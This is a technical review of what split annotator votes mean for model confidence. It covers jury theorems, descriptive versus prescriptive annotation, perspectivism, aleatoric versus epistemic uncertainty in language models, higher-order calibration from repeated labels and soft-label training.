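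This matters even if only one photograph in ten is misleading. If each judge is right 30% of the time on the misleading photographs and 63.3% of the time on the rest, the average judge is still right 60% of the time. But a majority of 101 judges is right on only about 90% of the photographs, because it almost always fails on the misleading ones, and no larger panel can do better than 90%. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a jury theorem with this more modest conclusion, that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups.

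Annotators usually have the same guidelines and lack the same context. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a comment that contains a reclaimed slur, where the right label depends on who wrote it. If the annotators see only the text, adding more of them won't settle which label is right.

We can learn how reliable a 60–40 vote on a factual question is by collecting many items with such votes, establishing the truth by other means (a biopsy, or a sharper photograph) and counting how often the majority was right. The majority could be right 60% of the time, but the votes don't guarantee that.

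### Questions without a hidden answer

Now suppose the hundred people answer the question "Do you personally find this comment hateful?" Each person reports a reaction, and there is no further fact for the sixty to be right about. As more people answer, the share who say yes settles near the population's share, perhaps 60%, and does not move toward certainty. Here a 60–40 vote justifies about 60% confidence that the next person from the same population will say yes.

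According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, jury theorems apply only to decisions that can be correct or incorrect, and whether values and preferences can be correct is controversial. Someone who thinks that moral questions have true answers could apply List's formula to a vote on one. But they would need to know how often people get such questions right, and there is no test that can check the answers the way a biopsy can check a diagnosis.

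### The objection to calibration by definition

The vote share is therefore a good forecast of how people will vote but a poor estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. Wagner and Abend (2026) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that several well-known papers confuse the two. They mainly criticize treating a language model's probabilities for words as probabilities of events in the world. If a coin favors heads and a model has to guess the next toss, it will be right most often if it always guesses heads. Its probability for the word "heads" should then be close to 1, however small the coin's bias. They recommend asking the model to state the probability in its answer.

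Wagner and Abend extend the argument from single guesses to populations. In a 2022 survey of American adults, about 80% said that the Earth is round, 10% said that it is flat and 10% were not sure. A model that reproduced these shares would assert that the Earth is flat in about one conversation in ten, and the person in that conversation would not learn about the other 90% of responses. The 10% is also a poor estimate of the probability that the Earth is flat, since a model with access to the evidence can do better than the public. Wagner and Abend therefore object to a 2022 paper by Baan and colleagues, which treats a classifier that outputs the annotator distribution as calibrated by definition. They argue that this conflates the proportion of annotators who choose an answer with the probability that the answer is correct. In an appendix, they add the jury argument that when judges are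 independent, the majority's share understates the probability that the majority is right, and they note that how independent judges are varies by domain.

The objection succeeds wherever there is a hidden answer and someone reads the score as the chance that the model has found it. But a developer who wants to represent a population's views can reply that the score only forecasts which label people will pick, without implying that the label is true. Baan and colleagues defended this reading in 2024. Wagner and Abend complain that ordinary text is a skewed sample of opinion, but they concede that a well-designed survey controls for such skew, so their complaint doesn't apply if the developer recruits annotators as carefully as a pollster would.

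The two sides are also closer than they look. When asked about the shape of the Earth, Wagner and Abend would prefer a model to answer that most people believe it is round, that the evidence supports them, and that a minority disagrees. To answer this way about a disputed comment, a model still needs an accurate estimate of the split. The 60% then becomes part of the answer instead of a measure of how much to trust it.

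### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

In toxicity labelling, "Do people find this comment hateful?" is a question about opinion, but "Does this comment break our rules?" may have a right answer even if the rules are arbitrary. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that dataset builders should choose between descriptive and prescriptive annotation. Descriptive annotation invites annotators to apply their own beliefs, so the labels work like a detailed survey, which is what a researcher studying attitudes to hate speech needs. Prescriptive annotation asks annotators to apply one belief written down in guidelines, whether they share it or not, which is what a platform needs to enforce a content policy. Such guidelines can be long. Those for Facebook's moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to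 300 pages.

Röttger and colleagues tested how much this choice changes the votes. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and every group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table shows how often two annotators in a group agreed, and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect agreement).

| Group | Question and guidance | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
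|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | The prescriptive question, with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group was asked the same question as the prescriptive group but agreed no more than the people who gave their personal views, so the detailed guidelines raised agreement, not the wording of the question. Most of the disagreement about these posts therefore came from people applying different standards, and it largely disappeared once they had a common one. High agreement doesn't show that the standard is a good one. Aroyo and Welty complain that strict guidelines force annotators into choices they don't believe in, and prescriptive annotation is designed to do exactly that.

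The right target for confidence depends on whether the labels are descriptive or prescriptive. With descriptive labels, the target is the annotator distribution, and Röttger and colleagues say that reducing such data to a majority label defeats its purpose. With prescriptive labels, the target is the answer the guidelines require, and a 60–40 vote means that some annotators misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear. The jury calculation then becomes relevant again. If the forty were careless, the majority is probably right. But if the guidelines have a gap, it affects all hundred annotators, and the remedy is to rewrite the rule. Baan and colleagues say that prescriptive datasets have no uncertainty in their labels by definition, so developers could safely train models to minimize expected calibration error (ECE) directly. That is true of an ideal prescriptive dataset,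 but Röttger and colleagues themselves expect some subjectivity to persist, because no guidelines cover every case.

Many datasets follow neither approach. Röttger and colleagues say that most earlier datasets in language technology did not address annotators' subjectivity. In such data, a 60–40 vote could mean that annotators held different opinions or that some of them failed to follow unwritten instructions.

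### The perspectivist case

Perspectivism is the view that data and models should preserve annotators' differing judgments. A weak version requires only that the data include several views, while a strong version requires that the model's output include them too. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for perspectivism and many of its problems.

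Part of the case rests on distinguishing two meanings of "bias". An annotator whose labels lie far from the average is biased in the statistical sense but not necessarily prejudiced. A member of the group that a comment attacks may know more about it than the other annotators do, in which case the average is misleading. Majority voting discards that annotator's label whenever most others disagree. Fleisig and colleagues cite a finding that aggregated labels disproportionately match those of white annotators. They also point out that disagreement isn't confined to matters of opinion, since image annotators differ on whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird.

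Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, sort the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the people. The task matters more than one might expect. In an experiment that Fleisig and colleagues describe, people judged either whether outfits had certain features or whether the same outfits broke a dress code that forbade those features. They were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code. A 60% share is therefore specific to the question asked, and the same people may split differently on the same item when the question has consequences.

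Khurana and colleagues distinguish two sources of disagreement in the data, ambiguity and what they call polyphony. If someone writes that they will "take this bitch out", readers may disagree because the comment is ambiguous. They can't tell whether the writer means a woman or a dog, and one more sentence of context could settle it. "I hate boomers" is clear, but people disagree about whether boomers can be targets of hate speech. This is polyphony, and more context won't remove it. Khurana and colleagues want models to tell the two apart and, where opinions differ, to match their output to how common each opinion is.

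### Carelessness, numbers and whose votes count

Critics of perspectivism can question the quality of the votes. Xu and Jurgens report a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Some of this inconsistency may reflect real uncertainty about hard items, but careless annotators who answer at random pull votes toward an even split. If a population divides 90–10 and a quarter of the annotators answer at random, the expected vote is 80–20. The usual solution is to drop annotators who disagree with the rest, but a perspectivist can't do this without also dropping people who hold minority views. Fleisig and colleagues suggest including test items so clear that honest disagreement is implausible, and checking how long annotators take.

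The number of annotators also matters. If 60% of people would choose a label, the share in a random sample of five will typically be off by about 22 percentage points, and in a sample of a hundred by about 5. A sample needs roughly 370 people to have a 95% chance of landing within 5 points. Röttger and colleagues similarly judge that a representative distribution for each item requires "dozens, if not hundreds" of annotators. They mention one study that collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but only for 15 examples.

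A larger sample doesn't help if it comes from the wrong population. Fleisig and colleagues note that American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, were whiter and younger than the US population. Platforms often set no limit on how many items one person labels, so a dataset may mostly record the views of its busiest workers. Reweighting by demographic group corrects only part of this. In one hate speech study they cite, people's use of social media and their opinions about toxic content helped a great deal in predicting disagreement. Race also helped, but gender and education did not.

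Models that predict individual annotators have a related weakness. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* that such models generally predict people who tend to agree with others better than they predict dissenters, whom perspectivists most want to preserve.

Even with a perfect sample, deciding how much weight to give each person's judgment is a choice of values. Counting everyone equally is a natural rule for a forecast of public opinion, but people are not equally informed about a comment or equally affected by what happens to it. Xu and Jurgens say that choosing whose perspectives to preserve is a normative decision, and they find that most fairness evaluations report gaps between groups without specifying which outcome would be fair.

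### Dividing the variation into parts

Whether a dataset's split votes reflect hard items, differing people or passing lapses is partly a statistical question. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt the methods that psychologists and survey researchers use for measurement error. In their framework, the label that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ depends on several parts:

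$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\; \beta_j,\; \rho_i,\; \sigma_{ijt})$$

The term $\mu_j$ is the item's shared meaning, and $\beta_j$ is its difficulty for everyone. The annotator's general tendency (for example, to be strict) is $\rho_i$, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ covers momentary lapses, such as those caused by fatigue. The interaction term $\delta_{ij}$ is the stable difference in how this annotator reads this item. If one true answer exists, $\delta_{ij}$ is zero and all the other variation is error, but if $\delta_{ij}$ is large, different people have different right answers.

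Chew and colleagues tried this on VariErr, a dataset of 500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI. Four annotators labeled each pair and explained their labels. Two months later the same four judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing whose it was. This gives a way to tell mistakes from differing views: a label counts as a person's own error if that person later rejects it. By the fitted model, a typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own labels. Items that supported more than one label had about nine times the odds of an error against the consensus, but lower odds of an error by the annotator's own later judgment. People stood by readings that others did not share. (The ninefold figure is partly circular, because the researchers used the annotators' own judgments to decide which items were ambiguous.)

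They then analyzed 7,710 judgments of whether a label made sense, and estimated how much of the variation came from each source:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|
| The item | 0.94 | 40% |
| The person judging the label | 1.16 | 49% |
| The person who gave the label | 0.02 | 1% |
| The pairing of the two people | 0.23 | 10% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a single shared truth, but their results support a weaker claim. By their own criterion, a shared truth should make the item's variance much larger than the rest, and individual truths should make the variance of labelers and pairings much larger than the item's. The results show neither pattern. The largest part of the variance comes from the judges, and a judge who rejects many explanations may just be strict. The pairings are the best sign that some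 people read sentences alike and others don't, but they account for a tenth of the variance, and even that estimate is uncertain with four annotators. Chew and colleagues also warn that two people may agree because they share a bad shortcut, such as relying on the words two sentences have in common.

The framework suggests that collecting repeated labels from the same people would help. A 60–40 vote could come from a population in which everyone wavers and says "toxic" six times in ten, or from one in which 60% always say it and 40% never do. One label per person can't distinguish these. If the annotators label the comment again after forgetting their first answer, people in the wavering population will repeat it only 52% of the time, while people in the divided population will always repeat it. VariErr comes close to such a test, but its annotators reviewed their old labels instead of labeling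 the items again from scratch. Chew and colleagues recommend that future datasets collect repeated judgments, which they expect to add only a modest cost.

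## Formal argument and tests: whether one distribution can show both uncertainties

Baan and colleagues argued in 2024 that one distribution shouldn't have to show both how people disagree and how likely the model is to be wrong. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues proved a version of this claim for language models and then tested it in *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026). They start with two medical questions. "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" has one correct answer, insulin, so a model that spreads its probability over several hormones is uncertain about the answer. "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" has several correct answers, so a similar spread over medications may reflect those answers rather than the model's uncertainty.

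### Splitting the loss

Let $\pi_k$ be the true share of answer $k$ and $p_k$ the model's probability for it. The model's expected log loss, also known as the cross-entropy, splits into two parts if one adds and subtracts $\log \pi_k$ inside the sum:

$$-\sum_k \pi_k \log p_k \;=\; -\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k \;+\; \sum_k \pi_k \log \frac{\pi_k}{p_k}.$$

The first part is the entropy of the true distribution, which no model can reduce. Tomov and colleagues define it as the aleatoric uncertainty. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the model's probabilities match the true shares exactly. They define this as the epistemic uncertainty.

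For a comment that splits readers 60–40, the readers' disagreement accounts for 0.97 bits of expected log loss. A model that outputs 60–40 adds nothing to this. A model that outputs 90–10 adds 0.45 bits, for a total of 1.42.

Computing either part requires the true distribution, which a system in use doesn't have. Engineers therefore estimate the model's ignorance from its outputs.

### Why the usual measures work when one answer is correct

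One common measure is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023. The model answers the same question many times (30 times in the tests by Tomov and colleagues). A second model groups answers that imply each other, so "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as the same answer. Adding up the probabilities in each group gives a distribution over meanings, and semantic entropy is the entropy of that distribution.

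Another approach uses an ensemble, a set of $M$ different models that all answer the same question. The usual measure of their disagreement is the mutual information, the entropy of their average forecast $\bar p$ minus the average entropy of their individual forecasts:

$$\mathrm{MI} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

If one model is certain of "yes" and another is certain of "no", their average is 50–50, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each model alone has an entropy of 0. The mutual information is the difference, 1 bit. If both models output 50–50, the mutual information is 0.

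When a question has one correct answer, aleatoric uncertainty is zero and epistemic uncertainty is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct answer. High entropy then guarantees high epistemic uncertainty, because if no answer has much probability, the correct one doesn't either. With two possible answers, an entropy of at least 0.97 bits means that neither has a probability above about 60%, so epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.74 bits. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the average forecast, so high mutual information gives the same kind of guarantee.

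Low entropy doesn't guarantee low epistemic uncertainty. A model that puts 90% on one of two answers has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.15 bits if that answer is correct and 3.3 bits if it isn't. But a model with a low average loss can't make many such mistakes. Suppose the average loss is 0.3 bits and the model puts at least 90% on one answer for 80% of the questions. Each confident mistake has a loss of at least 3.3 bits, so at most 11% of the confident answers can be wrong.

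### The same output from an informed and a mistaken model

These guarantees no longer hold when a question may have several correct answers. Suppose a model outputs 60% for "toxic" and 40% for "not toxic". If readers split 60–40 the same way, its epistemic uncertainty is zero. If every reader would say "not toxic", its epistemic uncertainty is $-\log_2 0.4$, or 1.3 bits. Any formula that uses only the output gives the same result in both cases.

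Tomov and colleagues prove this for every possible output over $K$ answers. If the true distribution equals the output, the epistemic uncertainty is zero. If the only correct answer is the one with the lowest probability in the output, the epistemic uncertainty is at least $\log K$, because that probability is at most $1/K$. The result applies to semantic entropy, the probability of the top answer and anything else calculated from a single output distribution.

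An ensemble provides several distributions, so it needs a separate argument. Tomov and colleagues imagine an ensemble in which each model is certain of a different answer. The mutual information is as high as it can be, but if the true distribution is even, the average forecast matches it perfectly and the epistemic uncertainty is zero. A defender of ensembles could reply that every model was wrong and the average was right by luck, but the definition Tomov and colleagues use counts only the distance between forecast and truth.

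The theorem shows that an informed and a mistaken model can look the same, but not how often they do. If most questions were similarly ambiguous, differences in entropy could still mostly reflect differences in knowledge.

### Tests on questions with several correct answers

Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions, so they adapted two existing collections, MAQA and AmbigQA. They counted how often English Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the question's keywords, using a language model to check that the passage supports the answer. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" they found heat 31 times, fuel 32 times and oxygen 25 times, so they set the true distribution at 35%, 36% and 29%. The new versions, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, have 468 and 2,553 questions. For comparison they used TriviaQA, whose questions have one correct answer.

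The score in the table is the chance that a measure puts two questions in the right order of epistemic uncertainty. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Measure | Model | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy | Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Mutual information | all three as an ensemble | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

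On MAQA\* the measures did little better than guessing. Scores on AmbigQA\* were higher, largely because many of its questions had almost no ambiguity. Scores fell as ambiguity increased, and many measures tended to rank the most ambiguous questions in the wrong order. Tomov and colleagues also trained small neural networks to predict epistemic uncertainty from the models' internal activations. These networks scored between 0.69 and 0.73 on TriviaQA and between 0.57 and 0.64 on the other two collections.

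The problem was worse with larger models. Semantic entropy scored 0.78 on TriviaQA and 0.69 on MAQA\* with the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters), and 0.93 and 0.52 with the 27-billion version. Tomov and colleagues explain that a small model often doesn't know any of the answers and scatters its guesses, so its entropy still reflects its ignorance. A model that knows the answers has less ignorance to detect. Models tuned to follow instructions gave the same answer nearly every time to most questions, even ambiguous ones, so their entropy fell to zero.

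The weak point of this test is that it treats Wikipedia's frequencies as the truth. A model that always answers "heat" to the question about the fire triangle is always correct. But Tomov and colleagues give each answer missing from the model's output a probability of 0.01, so by their formula this model has an epistemic uncertainty of more than 2.7 bits. They found similar counts in two other large text collections, which shows that the counts are reliable but not that a model should match them. They also concede that nobody has shown that language models would approach these frequencies with unlimited data. Their results therefore show only that the measures don't track a model's distance from Wikipedia's frequencies, not that they don't track its ignorance.

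### Missing knowledge, several valid answers and unclear questions

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, avoided this problem by scoring whether answers were correct. They built 539 triplets of questions from MAQA questions that have a list of valid answers. GPT-5 rewrote each question in three ways, and people checked and corrected the results. The first version has a single correct answer, so any uncertainty should come from missing knowledge. The second asks for one item from the list, such as one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, and accepts any of them. The third removes a necessary detail from the first version. For example, a question about the first club to win three named football cups instead refers to "those tournaments", and the model is right only if it asks which ones or declines to answer.

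Goloburda and colleagues tested 20 measures on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, in the same sizes Tomov and colleagues used in their main tests. They discarded each model's most uncertain answers step by step and recorded how much the accuracy of the rest improved. A score of 1 means the measure did as well as a perfect ranking, and 0 means it did no better than discarding answers at random. Each cell gives the scores for Llama, Gemma and Qwen, in that order. The last column mixes the unclear questions with the single-answer ones.

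| Measure | One correct answer | Several valid answers | Unclear questions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.61 / 0.61 / 0.53 | 0.64 / 0.48 / 0.53 | 0.53 / 0.43 / 0.39 |
| Average entropy per token | 0.57 / 0.59 / 0.57 | 0.54 / 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.49 / 0.38 / 0.42 |
| Semantic density | 0.74 / 0.59 / 0.47 | 0.53 / 0.40 / 0.49 | 0.66 / 0.35 / 0.32 |
| Stated probability | 0.43 / 0.44 / 0.57 | 0.20 / 0.34 / 0.40 | 0.37 / 0.46 / 0.56 |

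The performance of two of these measures fell the most when questions had several valid answers. Semantic density, which measures how much of the probability lies on answers close in meaning to the model's main one, performed much worse for Llama and Gemma. The stated probability, which is the model's own written estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, performed worse for all three models. Goloburda and colleagues explain the general problem with a calculation. If a question has $N$ equally good answers and the model knows them all, each gets a probability of $1/N$, so a measure based on the probability of the answer gives an uncertainty of $\log N$. With sixteen good answers, that is 4 bits, even though any of the model's answers would be correct.

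Semantic entropy, however, got slightly better for Llama, stayed level for Qwen and got worse only for Gemma. This is much milder than the near-random scores on MAQA\*, even though both sets of questions come from MAQA. The most likely reason is the different target. A model that can name several desert animals will spread its answers over them, but a model that can name none may scatter its guesses even more widely, so entropy can still help to predict which answers are wrong. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, report that MAQA's creators had also found entropy and answer consistency to be robust when questions have several answers.

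Semantic entropy performed worse on unclear questions for all three models. The models asked for clarification at most 3.5% of the time and otherwise picked one interpretation. If a model picks the same interpretation every time, its answers agree and its semantic entropy is low. The stated probability was the best measure on these questions for Qwen and the second best for Gemma, but among the weaker ones for Llama. Even when a question has only one correct answer, a model may repeat the same mistake in every sample, which consistency-based measures would not detect.

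No measure did best in every setting. Goloburda and colleagues point out that each source of uncertainty calls for a different response: a model should look the answer up or abstain when it lacks knowledge, can give one or more answers when several are valid, and should ask what the user means when the question is unclear. A single score gives no basis for choosing between these responses.

### What a second label reveals

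Tomov and colleagues suggest training models to represent the two uncertainties instead of trying to recover them afterwards, and they point to two 2024 papers that do so. Both papers rely on items with more than one label.

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, explain the idea with X-rays. A model gives a 50% chance that a broken bone needs a cast, and it gives the same 50% to many other scans. Perhaps every one of these scans divides doctors evenly. Or perhaps half of the scans clearly call for a cast and half clearly don't, and the model can't tell which are which. If each scan has one label from one doctor, half the labels will be "yes" in both cases, and no amount of such data will distinguish them. A second, independent label for each scan does:

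| | Both say yes | One of each | Both say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scan divides doctors evenly | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Doctors agree on every scan, but the model can't tell which way | 50% | 0% | 50% |

A model that predicts pairs of labels accurately will therefore give two yeses a probability of 25% in the first case and 50% in the second, although it gives a single "yes" a probability of 50% in both.

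The same calculation works for any split. If a share $q$ of annotators would say yes to an item, two independent annotators both say yes with probability $q^2$. Averaged over all the items that the model can't tell apart, this is

$$\mathbb{E}[q^2] = (\mathbb{E}[q])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(q).$$

The variance measures the model's own uncertainty. It equals the chance that two answers are both yes minus the square of the chance that a single answer is yes. For the scans, it is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 in the first case and 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 in the second. For comments with a score of 0.6, the chance that two readers both say "toxic" is 36% if every comment splits readers 60–40, and 60% if readers are unanimous on every comment.

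The labels have to be independent. Two doctors who discuss a doubtful scan before answering will tend to agree, which makes real disagreement look like the model's ignorance. Pairs of labels also can't reveal a mistake that all annotators share.

### Training models on pairs

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, compare the method to letting a student peek at someone else's answer. A student who already knows the material gains nothing by peeking. They train a model to predict two annotators' labels for each item, with the first label available when it predicts the second. Then they measure how much seeing an answer $y$ raises the model's probability that the next annotator will give the same answer:

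$$V(y) = p(y)\,\bigl[\,p(y \mid \text{first label was } y) - p(y)\,\bigr].$$

If the model has learned that a scan divides doctors evenly, a first "yes" leaves the probability of a second "yes" at 50%, and $V$ is 0. If the model can't tell whether the scan is a clear "yes" or a clear "no", a first "yes" raises the probability to 100%, and $V$ is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the variance from the previous calculation. Only training requires pairs of human labels, because afterwards the engineers give the model its own answer as if it came from an annotator.

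Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on pairs, $V$ equals the expected squared distance between the model's probability and the true share. So if $V$ is 0.0005 for a group of items, the model's probability is within 10 percentage points of the true share for at least 95% of them. This doesn't guarantee that the model is accurate on any single item.

The tests used CIFAR-10H, the collection of small photographs with about 50 labels each, and a harder version made by adding categories and scrambling the central pixels. The table compares each method's prediction of its own squared error with the actual error. SNGP is a type of network designed to give better uncertainty estimates.

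| Method | Predicted error | Actual error | Predicted error, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP alone | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| SNGP trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error almost tripled on the harder version, but its predicted error didn't change. Networks can agree because they have all failed to learn the same pattern, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The network trained on pairs predicted its own error almost exactly. All three methods were 94.9% accurate on the ordinary photographs. The other methods received the same two labels per photograph as separate examples, so the advantage of training on pairs came from keeping the labels together rather than from extra data.

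There is less evidence for text. Johnson and colleagues trained a small, 19-million-parameter language model to make true statements about the digits of pi. Many statements about a digit are true (that it is even, or how its name is spelled), so a low probability for one doesn't mean it is false. Filtering statements by how much the model gained from peeking left fewer false ones than filtering by probability, and did at least as well as grouping answers by meaning. But for some statements the method gave a confidence above 1, occasionally above 10,000, which is impossible for a calibrated model. They attribute this to the difficulty of calibrating predictions over all possible pairs of sentences.

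### Higher-order calibration

Two labels per item are enough to determine the average and variance of the share of annotators who choose a given label, but different patterns can have the same average and variance. In one group of comments, half might be labeled "toxic" by 75% of annotators and the other half by 25%. In another group, three quarters might split annotators evenly, while an eighth are labeled "toxic" by everyone and an eighth by no one. Both groups have an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.0625, and even three labels per comment can't distinguish them. Four labels can, because all four would be "toxic" for 16.0% of comments in the first group and 17.2% in the second.

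Ahdritz and colleagues therefore extend the idea to any number of labels. Their models predict a mixture, which is a list of possible vote shares with a probability for each, such as "50–50 for certain" or "an even chance of 100–0 and 0–100". A model has higher-order calibration if, among items that receive the same mixture, the true vote shares occur in the predicted proportions. They prove that, for such a model, the aleatoric uncertainty computed from a mixture equals the average true disagreement on those items, whatever the data distribution. The rest of the total entropy is epistemic uncertainty, which measures how much the true vote shares vary among those items.

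Nobody observes the true vote shares, so Ahdritz and colleagues define a weaker property that developers can check with $k$ labels per item. The gap between this property and full higher-order calibration shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. Two labels per item are enough if disagreement is measured by $4q(1-q)$, but the usual entropy measure requires more.

This doesn't require training a new model. In their test on CIFAR-10H, Ahdritz and colleagues took an ordinary image classifier and grouped half of the photographs by its top answer and confidence. For each group, they recorded how the annotators' votes split on each photograph, and used those splits as the predicted mixture for new photographs in the group. The estimates of human disagreement became more accurate with more labels per photograph, and improved considerably with more than two. The photographs with mostly epistemic uncertainty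 showed objects from odd angles or in tight close-ups, but people recognized the objects easily. Those with mostly aleatoric uncertainty were mainly poor or ambiguous pictures, though one that looked clear, of a cat in someone's arms, had also divided the annotators.

The method needs several independent labels for each item, which are sometimes impossible to get. A patient's illness, for example, has only one outcome. The number of examples needed also grows quickly with the number of possible answers and with $k$.

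*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) applies pair prediction to numerical forecasts and proves that a model trained with one label per input can estimate only the total uncertainty. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a condition called epistemic calibration. It separately checks forecasts that have the same average but different amounts of stated doubt, so that errors in one set can't cancel errors in another. But the condition compares only the average of each forecast with the outcomes. A model that answered "50–50 for certain" for every X-ray in the second case would pass, although doctors agree on every scan.

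Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, avoid having to estimate the true distribution by simulating worlds in which they can calculate the exact probability of each outcome. They describe cases from these worlds in short memos. One memo about a scientific paper, for example, corresponds to an 86% chance of acceptance. They can therefore measure the KL divergence directly, without relying on Wikipedia counts or a limited number of annotators. When one model, Jev, received more labeled examples, its divergence fell for peer review and credit risk but hardly changed for detecting hidden messages.

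### Signals of ambiguity without repeated labels

Many datasets have only one label per item, but a developer may still be able to tell which questions are ambiguous. To predict errors, Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained one small predictor for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones, then combined the two according to how likely each question was to be ambiguous. For some uncertainty measures, this raised the score that Goloburda and colleagues use by more than 0.1. It also helped on TriviaQA, where they report that about 16% of the questions turn out to be ambiguous.

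Their results also show that the spread of a model's answers reveals little about ambiguity. In pairs of one ambiguous and one clear question from AmbigQA, the semantic entropy of Llama 3.1 8B's answers was higher for the ambiguous question only 54% of the time. A classifier that used the model's internal activations ranked the two correctly up to 73% of the time. A model's internal state can thus contain information about ambiguity that its answers hardly show.

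Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, measure a question's ambiguity without using answers. They ask a language model to list ways to clarify the question, group those that mean the same, and calculate the entropy of the groups. They argue that answers can both hide ambiguity and suggest it where there is none. A model with information about only one version of a television series may give the same answer for every version, while a model that is sensitive to wording may give different answers to two phrasings of the same clear question. On three benchmarks, their method ranked an ambiguous and a clear question correctly 63% of the time, compared with 61% for methods that use answers. The gain is small, but their method produced 4 to 26 times less text.

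### Disputes over the two terms

Nahum and colleagues and Tomov and colleagues use "aleatoric uncertainty" to mean almost opposite things. Nahum and colleagues apply it to questions that a clarification can settle, such as "Who won the championship in 2024?", and leave out clear questions with several valid answers. Tomov and colleagues count only irreducible ambiguity as aleatoric, so they study clear questions with several valid answers and leave out those that a clarification can settle. A method could therefore succeed at estimating aleatoric uncertainty in one paper and fail in the other without the results contradicting each other.

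Epistemic uncertainty has the same problem. By Tomov and colleagues' definition, the imagined ensemble whose models are each certain of a different answer has no epistemic uncertainty if its average prediction happens to match the truth. Ahdritz and colleagues compute epistemic uncertainty from the predicted mixture alone, so with two answers the same ensemble has 1 bit, the maximum. The first definition measures how wrong a forecast is, and the second measures how much the model's possible forecasts differ. The second can be computed before anyone knows the truth, when a system has to decide whether to ask for help.

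ProbabilityBench shows that the line between the two uncertainties depends on the information available, just as a coin toss becomes partly predictable to someone who knows the coin's physical state. In each of its simulated worlds, a fixed rule determines the outcome. The outcome is uncertain only because the memo leaves out some of the facts the rule uses, and Dai and colleagues make a task more uncertain by hiding more of them. No model can reduce this uncertainty with the memo alone, so it is aleatoric for the model, but a person with the full file could reduce it.

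Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to the measures more than to the terms. They argue that semantic entropy and similar methods only group a model's answers by similarity, which shows whether the model is consistent but not whether it is correct. They compared the 10% of questions that different measures ranked as most uncertain. The lists from semantic entropy and from asking the model whether its answer was true shared about 15% of their questions, where about 10% would be expected by chance. If both methods measured the same underlying uncertainty, the overlap should have been much larger. They add that nobody can observe how uncertain a model ought to be, so researchers have to check these measures against correct answers, which are also hard to establish for open-ended questions.

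Repeated labels partly answer this last objection. They can show how often two people disagree about an item and whether one person's label improves the forecast of the next person's. Developers can check a model's predictions of both quantities without deciding which to call aleatoric or epistemic. The labels still can't show how uncertain a model should be about the truth.

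## Training experiments: learning from the spread of labels

Developers who have several labels per item can also use them to train the model in the first place. With soft labels, the loss compares the model's probabilities with the whole annotator distribution. For a comment that 60% of annotators call toxic, a model that gives "toxic" a probability of $p$ has a loss of

$$L(p) = -0.6\,\log_2 p \;-\; 0.4\,\log_2 (1-p).$$

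This is lowest at $p = 0.6$. With the majority label, the loss is just $-\log_2 p$, which keeps falling as $p$ approaches 1.

| Probability for "toxic" | Loss with the soft label | Loss with the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 0.90 | 1.42 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 2.67 | 0.01 |

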